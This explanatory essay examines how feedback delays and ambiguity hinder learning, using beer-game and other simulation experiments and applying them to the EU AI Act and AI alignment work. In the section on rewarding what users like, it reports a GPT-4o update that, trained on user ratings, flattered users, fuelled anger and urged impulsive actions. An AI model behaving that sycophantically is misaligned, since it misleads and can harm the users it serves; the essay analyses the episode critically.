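# How delayed and ambiguous feedback distorts learning in AI governance and alignment research

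## What are delayed and ambiguous feedback, and where do they arise in AI?

Feedback is information about the results of an action that can change the next action. A feedback delay is the time between an action and when its results reach the person who acted. Feedback is ambiguous when a result fits several explanations. Both occur in AI. A parliament can pass an AI law years before anyone can see its effects, and a company can change how it trains a model and get a result that looks good for the wrong reason.

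### The diner and the supply line

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used a restaurant to show how delay can make a sensible rule fail. A diner orders dinner whenever still hungry. The kitchen needs time, so the diner is still hungry when the waiter next passes, and orders again. The ordering stops only when the first dinner arrives, with the others already on their way. If the kitchen takes twenty minutes and the waiter passes every five, the diner will have ordered four dinners before eating anything. If the kitchen is half as fast, the diner will have ordered eight. The same rule works for hammering a nail until it no longer sticks out, because each blow moves the nail immediately and the carpenter can see the result before striking again.

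Sterman works in system dynamics, the study of how delays and accumulations shape the behaviour of whole systems, and the field has names for what the diner overlooks. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as food in the stomach or goods in a warehouse. Flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. If A is the rate of arrival and L the rate of loss, the stock at time t is

S(t) = S(0) + ∫ (A − L) dt

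The supply line consists of actions already taken whose effects have not yet arrived, which for the diner means the dinners still in the kitchen. It is a stock too. Orders O fill it and arrivals drain it:

SL(t) = SL(0) + ∫ (O − A) dt

The right amount to have in the supply line depends on the delay. A retailer who wants 1,000 widgets a week from a supplier who takes six weeks to deliver should always have 6,000 on order. If the delay doubles, the retailer has to keep 12,000 in mind while looking at the same half-empty shelf.

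Stocks can also make a good decision look useless for a while. As *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems* points out, a stock changes only through its flows, so changing a flow affects the stock gradually. For example, a rule that keeps unsafe products off the market does not remove the ones people already own.

Sterman used "feedback" to mean both information and the changes that people's actions cause in the conditions they face next. For example, a firm that raises production alters the price at which it can sell. Most players of his "beer game", a simulated supply chain, blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused. In *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, O'Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026) sum up decades of laboratory work similarly, saying that people misperceive feedback, are insensitive to delays and misjudge accumulation, even in fairly simple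 systems.

### Three parts of delay

Regulators and researchers often do not notice an action's effect as soon as it occurs, so it helps to split the delay in feedback into three parts. The effect delay is the time between an action and its effect. The detection delay is the time between the effect and someone noticing it. The decision delay is the time between someone noticing the effect and a decision changing.

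Sterman separated the lag before an action takes effect from the lag before a manager perceives the change. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, adds the slowness of institutions. Liu's example of a long detection delay involves embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that combine AI with a body. Mobile robots take over the carrying in a warehouse, while the workers keep their jobs picking, packing and checking. Employment statistics record whether people have jobs, so a large change in the work can go on for some time without showing in the figures.

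Liu divides governance lag into observational, institutional and distributive lags. Observational lag is the same as the detection delay. Institutional lag is close to the decision delay, and it lasts until a government changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or starts to deliver money or other support. A public statement or a preliminary consultation does not end it. Distributive lag is the time until help reaches the workers or regions that the technology has hurt, so it combines the decision delay with the effect delay of whatever the government then does. Liu measures from when firms deploy the machines, but anyone who wants to know whether a rule works has to measure from the rule's adoption, and has nothing to observe until the rule takes effect.

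Distinguishing the three delays matters because they have different remedies. Better reporting shortens the detection delay but not the other two. It can also give a false sense of speed. Liu notes that a government may respond quickly to the deployments it can see while reports cover only a small share of all deployments.

### Four sources of ambiguity

Suppose a regulator introduces a safety rule, and reports of serious AI incidents fall from twelve in the year before to eight in the year after. The rule may have worked, but the fall may also be due to chance. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, the difference between two yearly counts has a standard deviation of about four and a half (the square root of twelve plus eight), so a drop of four would not be unusual.

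Other causes may have acted at the same time, such as developers releasing better models or customers no longer using a troublesome product. To separate the rule's effect from theirs, we would have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. A similar country or a group of unaffected firms can sometimes serve as a substitute, but a good one can be hard to find when a law covers a whole market at once.

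Lastly, the measure may have changed the behaviour it measures. Firms that know the regulator counts incident reports have a reason to file fewer. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) uses complex systems theory to argue more broadly that regulated companies learn and reorganise in response to rules, often moving risk elsewhere instead of removing it. It also argues that a rule's largest effects may come long after its introduction.

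Waiting longer for feedback resolves only part of its ambiguity. More years of data reduce the role of chance, but they also allow more time for other causes to accumulate and for firms to adapt to the measure.

### A law: the EU AI Act

AI governance means steering how people develop and use AI, through laws, technical standards, company policies and the bodies that enforce them. The most ambitious AI law so far is the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026; the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act; and the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Act's review clause.

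| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules start to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
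| 2 August 2029 | First full evaluation of the Act due |
| 2 August 2031 | Assessment of enforcement due |

The effect delay is long by design, and it has grown. The high-risk rules rest on technical standards that the Commission requested in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard by October 2026, so the amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. Even after the rules start, they will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. The number of older systems outside the rules will fall slowly. Some effects may come early, since firms can prepare before a duty binds them, which makes it even harder to compare outcomes before and after the rules start.

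The detection delay depends partly on when an evaluation is required. The amendment postponed the rules but not the evaluation dates, so the last high-risk rules will have applied for one year, rather than the two originally planned, when the first full evaluation is due.

The decision delay for the original Act was about three years, from proposal to publication. The amendment shows that the Union can move faster, since the law changed some fifteen months after the first missed standards deadline. The European Union attributes the amendment to late standards, late national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. These reasons are feedback about putting the law into practice. No one could have learned whether the high-risk rules protect anybody, because they did not yet apply. Legislators also acted on a harm that was already plain to see. The same amendment bans AI systems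 that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The Act's high-risk rules are still in what Sterman calls the supply line, meaning they have been adopted but do not yet apply. A politician who sees a hiring tool discriminate in 2026, concludes that the Act has failed and calls for another law is responding a second time before the first response has taken effect. The politician could fairly reply that the rules have already been postponed once. Anyone accounting for the supply line therefore has to estimate how many of the pending rules will take effect.

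### A training technique: rewarding what users like

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of their work concerns training. Developers first train a language model on a lot of text, then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy, something measurable used in place of what one cares about.

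In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on a new reward signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model aimed to please users by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

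All three delays were short here. The training had changed the model's behaviour before the release on 25 April, users complained almost immediately, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Few regulators will get feedback within three days. Yet OpenAI might have learned of the problem before the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company's offline evaluations had missed the problem, that some testers had found the model slightly "off", and that good A/B test results persuaded the company to go ahead anyway.

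An A/B test gives one group of users the new version and another group the old one, then compares the results. This provides about as good a counterfactual as possible, and with enough users it also accounts for chance and other causes. But the test could not correct for a flawed measure. It recorded what users liked, and training had pushed the model towards what users like, so a larger test would have produced the same wrong answer with more statistical confidence.

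In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Anyone can spot gushing praise within hours, but it takes months to find out whether a chatbot's constant agreement leaves a person more isolated or less sensible, and by then the model has changed. Willison (2025) counted five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch about a year earlier. If a harm took a year to appear, the developers would have to work out which of several versions had caused it.

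### The pace of laws and the pace of models

The AI Act will have taken about seven years to go from proposal to full application. GPT-4o had five major updates within about a year, by Willison's count.

These are different kinds of quantity, so one should not make too much of the ratio. A law against discriminatory hiring does not go out of date because the software improves. But the pace of model development does change the systems that evaluators study. Lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, to the Commission's 2021 proposal before the Act was finished, and an evaluation in 2029 will partly describe systems that developers have already replaced.

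Writers on technology policy call the widening gap between technical change and legal adaptation the pacing problem. In the expert survey behind *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 81% of respondents thought AI development was likely or very likely to outrun governments' capacity to regulate it over the next ten years. This is opinion, though from people who follow the subject closely. One respondent noted that the AI Act took several years to draft, yet many people still thought it was rushed and too early. Faster lawmaking shortens one delay, but it also means deciding with less evidence.

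A result is useful only if it arrives while changing course is still practical and rules out some of the competing explanations. The GPT-4o complaints met both conditions as feedback on the model's flattery, but neither as feedback on lasting effects on users. AI governance and alignment research therefore both depend on what people can learn in time to act on it. No experiment has tested this directly with AI regulators or alignment researchers. The closest controlled evidence comes from experiments in which people run simulated factories, fisheries and supply chains, and how far it applies to AI is debatable.

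## How badly do people manage systems with delays?

In Sterman's beer game, customer demand changed only once, yet the average team paid about ten times what it would have paid by following a simple ordering rule. The game has become the standard demonstration of how badly people handle delays, and later experimenters have changed its rules to find out why.

### The beer game

Four players run a beer supply chain. Customers buy from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Each week every player receives beer, fills the incoming order as far as stock allows, and decides how much to order, which is their only decision. Order slips and cases both take time to travel, so beer arrives at least four weeks after the retailer, wholesaler or distributor orders it, and later if the supplier has run out. The factory has unlimited capacity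 and always gets its beer after three weeks.

Everyone starts with 12 cases in stock, and four cases a week move through the chain. In week 5 customer demand rises from four cases a week to eight and stays there. Only the retailer sees this. The others see the orders of the player next to them, and nobody may discuss strategy. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Each player puts a dollar into a kitty, which goes to the team with the lowest total cost.

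Sterman collected 48 games over four years, with 192 players who included MIT students and business executives. The players kept their records by hand. He discarded the games with substantial bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players, with these averages:

| Role | Peak weekly order (cases) | Worst backlog (cases) | Highest stock (cases) | Cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
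| Retailer | 15 | 25 | 20 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 46 | 41 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | 49 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 23 | 50 | $380 | $54 |

Customers never ordered more than eight cases a week, yet the factory's orders peaked at 32. In most games, stocks ran down, everyone ordered more, and backlogs were worst between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer arrived, and a few weeks later the warehouses were full and orders collapsed. The swings grew larger from retailer to factory, a pattern supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect.

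The benchmark is the cost of a simulated team that follows a simple ordering rule and has no more information than the players had. However, Sterman searched for the rule settings that did best against this particular demand, so they contain some hindsight. The ratio of ten therefore probably overstates what a sensible newcomer could have saved.

The selection of games has the opposite effect, because the games Sterman discarded tended slightly to be the most expensive ones. Turner, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students*, partly avoided this problem by recalculating each team's costs from its orders. They had to drop only 20 of 64 teams, from all parts of the ranking. The remaining 44 teams, mostly experienced ranch managers and conservation professionals, spent over 23 times Sterman's benchmark.

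### The ordering rule

To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

orders = expected demand + a(S′ − stock − b × supply line)

Orders cannot fall below zero, and stock means the beer on hand minus any beer the player owes. The number a is the share of the shortfall the player tries to correct each week. The number b is the share of the supply line the player takes into account. If b is 1, the player counts a case on order as much as a case in the warehouse, and if b is 0, the player ignores each order until it arrives. The target S′ is the stock the player wants plus b times the supply line the player wants.

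Suppose a shop sells eight cases a week, deliveries take three weeks, and the manager wants 12 cases in stock. Normally the manager orders eight cases a week and has 24 on the way. One night four cases break. The manager tries to correct the whole shortfall each week, so a is 1. The target S′ is 12 for a manager who ignores the supply line and 36 for one who counts it. Each week the manager counts the stock and places an order before that week's delivery and sales.

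| Week | Stock, b = 0 | Order, b = 0 | Stock, b = 1 | Order, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

A manager who counts the cases already on order orders the four missing cases once and then waits, while one who ignores them orders the four cases four times, because the shelf looks just as short every week until the first replacements arrive. Stock then climbs to twice the target, and the manager stops ordering for four weeks. By week 13 the shop owes its customers four cases and the manager is ordering 24, even though demand has been eight cases a week throughout and the manager knew it.

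The damage also depends on a, how strongly a manager reacts. The average beer-game player had an a of 0.26. A manager who reacted that mildly and ignored the supply line would overshoot the target by less than two cases, and the swings would die away. (The mathematics of delay explains how strong a reaction must be before they don't.) A manager who counts the whole supply line can safely react strongly, as Sterman's benchmark team does with a and b both equal to 1.

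The players' average b was 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of their supply line. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders. That is a lot for such a simple rule, but it does not prove that players had any such formula in mind.

Two factories show the difference that b makes. The player at the Grizzly factory had a b of zero, meaning they counted none of the supply line. When the distributor's orders rose from four cases to 20, this player's orders rose from four to 50, and the factory ended up with 69 cases in stock. The Suds factory faced a larger surge, with its distributor's orders reaching 50 cases, but its player counted the whole supply line. The factory's orders peaked before its backlog did and varied less than the distributor's.

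Sterman's estimates of the weight that individual factory players gave to pending orders average about 0.25, which is lower than the figure for all players. The risk that a supplier is out of stock could justify giving pending orders less weight, but the factory does not face that risk because its beer always arrives on time.

### What the players thought had happened

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what the customers had ordered. Most drew orders rising to a peak of between 12 and 40 cases a week and then falling, sometimes to zero. Players at the factory and the distributor tended to draw the largest swings. Many players were shocked to see the actual figures, and some did not believe them. When Sterman asked how they could do better, many wanted better forecasts of customer demand.

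These players had reason to think demand had risen and fallen. The factory's only customer is the distributor, whose orders really did rise and fall. The players' mistake was to assume that the swings had started with the beer drinkers and that their own orders had not contributed. This mistake leads people to the wrong remedy, which is better forecasting. The manager in the shop example had a perfect forecast, and it did not help.

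### One player with complete information

The obvious objection to the beer game is that anybody might do badly under its conditions. The game hides customer demand from three of the four players, keeps the players from talking to each other, and rushes them.

In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman removed all of these obstacles in an experiment on capital investment. One person ran the whole industry that makes machines for the rest of the economy. The screen showed every quantity in the system, including the supply line, and the player could view a graph of the game so far and take as long as necessary. The only unknown was how many machines the consumer-goods industry would order. That number rose from 450 to 500 in the third round and stayed there.

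The task is harder than it looks because machine makers need machines too. A player who orders more capacity adds to the total demand for machines, so the shortage gets worse before it gets better. The score was the average gap between capacity and the production that customers wanted, and perfect play would have scored 19.

The 49 players included economists, engineering students and several company presidents. Their average score was 591, or 31 times the optimum. Excluding one disastrous game, the average was still 432. The best player scored 78. In one typical game, a 10% rise in demand led the player to build more than three times the original capacity, which took 24 simulated years to wear out. Only four players got the industry back into balance before the end.

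Sterman fitted a similar ordering rule to these 49 games. In 27 of them, the weight on the supply line was zero or statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the supply line was on the screen throughout.

He then simulated the rule on a computer with the players' average settings, and it produced the familiar swings. When he cut the link between the player's orders and total demand, the same settings brought the industry smoothly back into balance. So the players' habits would have suited a small firm whose purchases do not affect the market, but they failed when each decision changed the conditions for the next. A regulator who sets rules for an entire market is in the same position as the players, because companies adapt to the rules.

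### Known demand and shared stock figures

The investment game differs from the beer game in too many ways to show how better information would have affected a supply chain. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) changed the information players had while keeping the supply chain the same.

In their first experiment, the experimenters told 44 business students that customers would order anywhere from zero to eight cases each week, with every number equally likely, and left this written on the board. In theory the bullwhip effect should then vanish, because nobody has to guess at a trend. After an initial adjustment, each player should order what the player below has just ordered. Instead, orders became more variable at 82% of the steps from one player to the next. All 44 students gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. On average, a case on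 order counted about an eighth as much.

Another 44 students then played with a chart that showed everyone's stock and backlog, updated each week. The variance of orders fell by about half for distributors and by 37% for factories, but by less than 10% for retailers and wholesalers. Croson and Donohue think that players far from the customer used the chart to anticipate orders. Yet 42 of the 44 still underweighted their own supply lines, an error that helps cause the swings in orders.

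Neither experiment tested the other half of the objection, because the players still could not talk. A little evidence comes from an informal version that Croson and Donohue also ran with professional logistics managers. They excluded one team because its distributor and factory had colluded, and that team had the worst result of the session, though one team proves very little. Among the 16 professionals who followed the rules, 15 underweighted the supply line.

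The players' silence could still account for some of the swings. Even when players know what customers will do, they don't know what their teammates will do, and Turner and colleagues cite research showing that this uncertainty contributes to the bullwhip effect. A cautious player might reasonably hold extra stock in response, but that would show up as a higher target S′. The experiments keep finding a low b instead, which means that players give too little weight to orders they have already placed, and they can keep track of those without talking to teammates.

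### Is delay really to blame?

These games combine delays with other difficulties, so poor results in them do not show how much harm delay does by itself. A few experimenters have varied these factors separately, and their results at first seem to conflict.

Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, had students adjust production to keep an inventory on target. Their production also affected sales, and Diehl varied the strength of this effect and the number of rounds it took. Scores got worse as the effect became stronger, whether production raised sales or lowered them. The length of the delay made no measurable difference, but only nine students finished, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of delay.

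Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, found nearly the reverse. Twenty-four engineering students managed the stock of a T-shirt factory. One group faced delays, another faced machinery that responded unevenly to instructions, and a third faced a feedback loop between stock, sales and production. Only delay worsened performance. Özgün and Barlas had subtracted the deviation that even perfect play could not avoid, so the unavoidable effect of the delay does not explain the worse results.

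The two designs put the delay in different places. For Diehl's students, production reached the inventory immediately, and only a side effect on sales was delayed. In the T-shirt factory, the action itself took effect late, as in the beer game. Feedback could do little harm in the factory, because it was strong only when stock was far from the target, and players without a delay reached the target quickly. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, again varied delay and feedback strength and found that both worsened performance.

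The T-shirt experiment also suggests that the harm from a delay depends on how the effect arrives as well as how long it takes. Longer delays did more damage when nothing happened for days and the full effect then arrived at once than when part of the effect came early, presumably because players could then see that something was coming. The finding is tentative, since the delay group had only eight students, but it is plausible. Similarly, a law that has no force until a fixed date gives lawmakers less early evidence of its effects than one that starts to change behaviour gradually.

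### Filling and draining

People make related mistakes even when there is no delay and nothing to manage. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, showed people a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a department store each minute. Most could identify when the most shoppers entered, but far fewer could identify when the store was fullest. Many picked the peak in arrivals, but the crowd keeps growing until departures overtake arrivals.

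People assume that a stock should follow the same pattern as its inflow, an error Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic. They tested whether difficulty reading graphs, unfamiliar settings or lack of effort explained the error, and none did. Strong technical training did not reliably prevent it either.

The same mistake could make a good safety rule look like a failure. If 100 unsafe AI products come into use each month and 20 go out of use, the number in use will still rise by 30 a month if a rule cuts new arrivals to 50.

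Fisheries combine accumulation with delay, since fish stocks take time to recover and boats last for years. Overfishing is usually explained as a tragedy of the commons, in which each fisher takes too much because others will take whatever is left. Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, removed that motive by giving each of 83 people, mostly from the Norwegian fisheries sector, sole rights to a simulated fish stock. They still built up 60% too much fishing capacity on average, and ran the stock down to 15% below its best level. This may be because an untouched stock gives excellent catches at first, which seem to justify more boats, and the boats are still there when the fish become scarce. Moxnes considered misperception of feedback the likely explanation, though the experiment rules out competition between fishers more firmly than it establishes misperception.

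These people worked in or around the industry they were simulating, so the problem is not confined to novices. Repeated play doesn't cure it either. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman (1993) found that average scores improved with practice, but complex feedback hurt performance as much as before.

### Other people's orders

Sterman himself thought it "not credible" that real managers forget what they have ordered. Firms keep records and have more time than players in a 90-minute game. American industry did show the beer game's pattern between 1947 and 1987, when materials output varied around its trend by about 10% and consumer goods output by about 6%, but that pattern could have other causes.

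Sterman thought the trouble in the real economy was that firms know their own plans but nobody knows the total. For example, nobody knows how many offices all property developers together are about to finish. Sterman noted that the markets most prone to boom and bust, such as commercial construction, machine tools and electronic components, have long delays and poor information about what competitors have under way.

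AI policy probably resembles this more than it resembles the Grizzly factory. A ministry can easily list its own pending rules, but it may know much less about what standards bodies, other governments and AI companies are preparing. If they all react to the same incident as though the others were doing nothing, the combined response can be far too large, even if each keeps perfect records of its own actions. Nobody has estimated b for a regulator, and it might well be close to 1 for one acting alone. It would be more useful to estimate the share of everyone else's pending action that a regulator takes into account.

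## Does experience teach people to do better?

Most players in these experiments were new to the game, and practice improves scores. But a player can improve by remembering what happened last time, without learning anything about delay that would help in a different situation.

### Five product launches

In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman had 122 students at MIT, mostly from its business school, each launch a new product in a simulated market. In each quarter of almost ten simulated years, the student set a price and a target for production capacity. Capacity took an average of four quarters to adjust. Sales grew as buyers told other people about the product, peaked as the market ran out of new customers, and then fell to the level of replacement purchases. A firm that had built enough capacity for the peak then had more than it could use.

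The conditions for learning were excellent. The students had as much time as they wanted and saw full results after every quarter, with no random noise. Each student played five markets, which differed in how strong word of mouth was and how often customers replaced the product.

Paich and Sterman compared the students' profits with those of a simple computer rule. The rule projected the latest sales growth forward, aimed for half the market, adjusted for backlogs and added a fixed markup to costs. They expected almost everyone to beat it because it ignored the coming saturation, but it earned more than the students in 492 of 565 games. They had tuned two of its settings to these markets, so it benefited from some hindsight, much like Sterman's benchmark in the beer game.

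The students' average profit rose from 13% of the rule's profit in the first game to 63% in the fifth, with no gain between the fourth and the fifth. If the students had come to understand booms, they should have improved most in the markets with the sharpest booms, but Paich and Sterman found no sign of this. Across all games, students lost an average of $121 million in the hardest market, where the rule made $229 million. In the easiest market, they made $605 million and the rule made $922 million.

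The students did learn roughly how big the market would get. Paich and Sterman fitted a decision rule to each game and estimated that the students' initial idea of the capacity they needed rose from about 300,000 units to nearly 900,000. Meanwhile, they paid less attention to actual sales. When sales rose 10%, they raised their capacity target by about 5% in the first game and about 3% in the fifth. They responded more to backlogs with experience, but still not enough. One student went straight to a capacity of about two million units and stayed there while orders passed five million.

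This approach raised scores because all five markets had the same number of potential customers. A real firm would have learned the wrong number if its next product had a much larger or smaller market.

### Twenty beer games

Fu and Gonzalez (2006), in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, gave people far more practice and got a more encouraging result. Twenty people each played the distributor in 20 beer games of 52 weeks, or 1,040 orders per person. Their average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the twentieth.

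Half of the players thought aloud during those three games. Their mentions of the supply line, which beginners tend to neglect, roughly tripled between the first game and the last. They rarely talked about planning ahead in the first game but commonly did so by the last. Players also began to watch what customers were ordering from the retailer, from which they could anticipate what the wholesaler would soon order from them.

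Another 20 people played with a simpler screen, which left out most of the information a distributor does not need. Their first game cost $218 on average, compared with $372 for the first group. The two groups' costs were about the same by the tenth game, so part of what the first group had to learn was which information to look at.

Fu and Gonzalez concluded that people can learn to control systems with delays, contrary to the pessimistic view they attribute to Sterman. Their conclusion holds for their game, but the game differs from the product market in several ways that make learning easier.

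One is repetition. Customer demand changed four times in each beer game, so each player saw 80 changes. The students launching products saw five booms, each in a market with different settings.

The two tasks also differed in how the player's own decisions affected demand. When the player was a distributor, a computer played the other three roles and passed orders along, so ordering too much did not change anyone's demand. In the product market, low prices and fast expansion brought customers in sooner, which made the boom steeper and the bust worse.

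Every beer game also used the same sequence of demand, with the timing of each change shifted by up to two weeks. Fu and Gonzalez never gave their practised players a new sequence, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing what demand to expect next. The remarks about the supply line suggest that the players had learned more than this, but only a test with unfamiliar demand could show how much.

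AI legislation is more like the product launches. At the seven-year pace of the EU AI Act, an official with a 35-year career could work on five such laws from start to finish, each dealing with different technology. Alignment researchers can repeat their experiments much more often, so they are more like the beer-game players, at least for effects that show up soon after training.

### Quick profits and slow ones

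The beer game has an obvious target, and a player who misses it can see the shortfall. It's harder to learn which of two strategies is better when the better one looks worse at first.

Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, studied this problem with a simulated service firm. Participants decided how much to pay the staff and how complex to make their work. Two combinations outperformed similar ones: a "low road" of low pay and simple tasks, and a "high road" of higher pay and more complex work done by skilled employees. The high road was 50% more profitable in the long run, but it required spending on staff and skills well before the benefits arrived.

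The first experiment, described in the conference paper *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, had 249 participants, who were recruited online and had passed a strict test of attention and understanding. The experimenters randomly assigned them to short or long delays, and to results with or without random noise. Everyone ran the firm for four rounds of 24 quarters, then chose the strategy they thought would perform best in the long term, with a reward for choosing well.

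Participants with long delays chose lower pay and simpler work, which moved them away from the most profitable strategy. In theory, they could have learned from four rounds of practice which strategy was most profitable, but the delay made this harder.

Noise reduced the profitability of people's choices mainly when delays were short. The estimated loss from noise was about seven times as large with short delays as with long ones. This difference is uncertain because it was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually require. Probably, people with short delays could learn how pay affected profit, and noise made the connection harder to see. People with long delays learned so little about it even without noise that there was less learning for noise to disrupt.

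Delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds together explained only 7% of the variation in how profitable their choices were, so most of the differences between individuals had other causes.

Delayed feedback can produce a preference for quick returns even without human impatience. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, simulated learners on a computer and found that delay led them to undervalue long-term strategies and abandon them early. There is also some evidence from real organisations. *Incremental Organizational Learning from Multilevel Information Sources* found that organisations adjusting a new practice while using it did not wait long enough before judging their earlier changes.

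When most people settle on the quick strategy, as they did in the service-firm experiment, few are left to show that the slow one works better. Similarly, if most alignment laboratories chose techniques that improve test scores within weeks, there might be no one to show the value of a technique that needed two years of work.

### Experienced managers

Rahmandad and Gary also tested experienced managers. Long delays drew them towards quick returns as well. Delay and uncertainty also led people to stick with the strategy they had favoured from the start, and the managers had more confidence in the views they held before seeing any results. When the simulated firm did not work as the managers expected, they performed worse than the general participants.

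When results are late and unclear, it's reasonable for people to rely more on what they already believe, and those whose beliefs are right will benefit. The managers did worse only where their beliefs did not fit the firm, so experience isn't a handicap in general.

AI regulators often have to rely on expectations formed in other fields. Someone who has regulated medicines for twenty years may expect testing before release to catch most serious problems, while someone from computer security may expect attackers to find new weaknesses after release and so consider frequent updates more important. Both views come from real experience and might be partly right about AI, but if feedback on AI rules is poor, either person could work on AI for years without learning where their earlier experience doesn't apply.

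### When experience deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to determine when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is often wrong. Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree but largely agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition.

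Experience teaches people to do better only if their environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what will happen next. People also need enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. Public information is little help in predicting share prices because traders have already used it, so long experience of picking shares teaches people very little.

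An environment can be regular enough to learn from even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players often lose after making good decisions, but those decisions still improve their chances, and over many hands players can learn which decisions are good. A regulator might likewise learn from noisy outcomes if there were enough of them and the relationship between decisions and outcomes stayed stable.

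The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives people accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased, as Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains. A weather forecaster works in a kind environment, because the weather arrives soon after the forecast and does not depend on it.

Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling patients' tongues, without washing hands in between. Many of them then fell ill because the doctor had infected them. More cases would only have made the doctor more confident. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings were also plentiful but misleading.

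Hogarth and colleagues later described the difference in terms of two settings, one where people acquire information and one where they use it (abstract quoted in Brooker, 2019, *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*). The environment is kind if the two settings match closely. The match was unusually close in Fu and Gonzalez's experiment, because the experimenters judged players on almost the same game they had practised.

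A professional can have real skill in one part of a job and little in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Success at tasks with quick results can make people overconfident about long-term judgements, where the feedback on their failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

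An AI official could therefore become very good at writing rules that companies understand without getting any better at telling which rules prevent harm. Similarly, an alignment researcher could become skilled at stopping a model's visible bad behaviour without learning to predict whether the change will last in new situations. Neither could tell from their own confidence which of these skills they had learned. Kahneman and Klein recommend judging expertise instead by how predictable the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it.

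They also note that simple formulas often beat professionals in unpredictable environments, partly because formulas treat similar cases consistently. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas did better than people in 63 and worse in eight. But a good formula needs many similar cases, a measurable outcome and fairly stable conditions. AI policy currently has few of these, so replacing officials' judgement with a formula would often be premature.

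### The capability trap

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from prompt, accurate feedback if an action has good effects first and bad effects later. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes a common case, in which people meet a target by taking time away from maintenance and learning. Output rises because they spend more hours producing, but their equipment and skills gradually get worse. They then need more hours to meet the same target, which leaves even less time for maintenance and learning.

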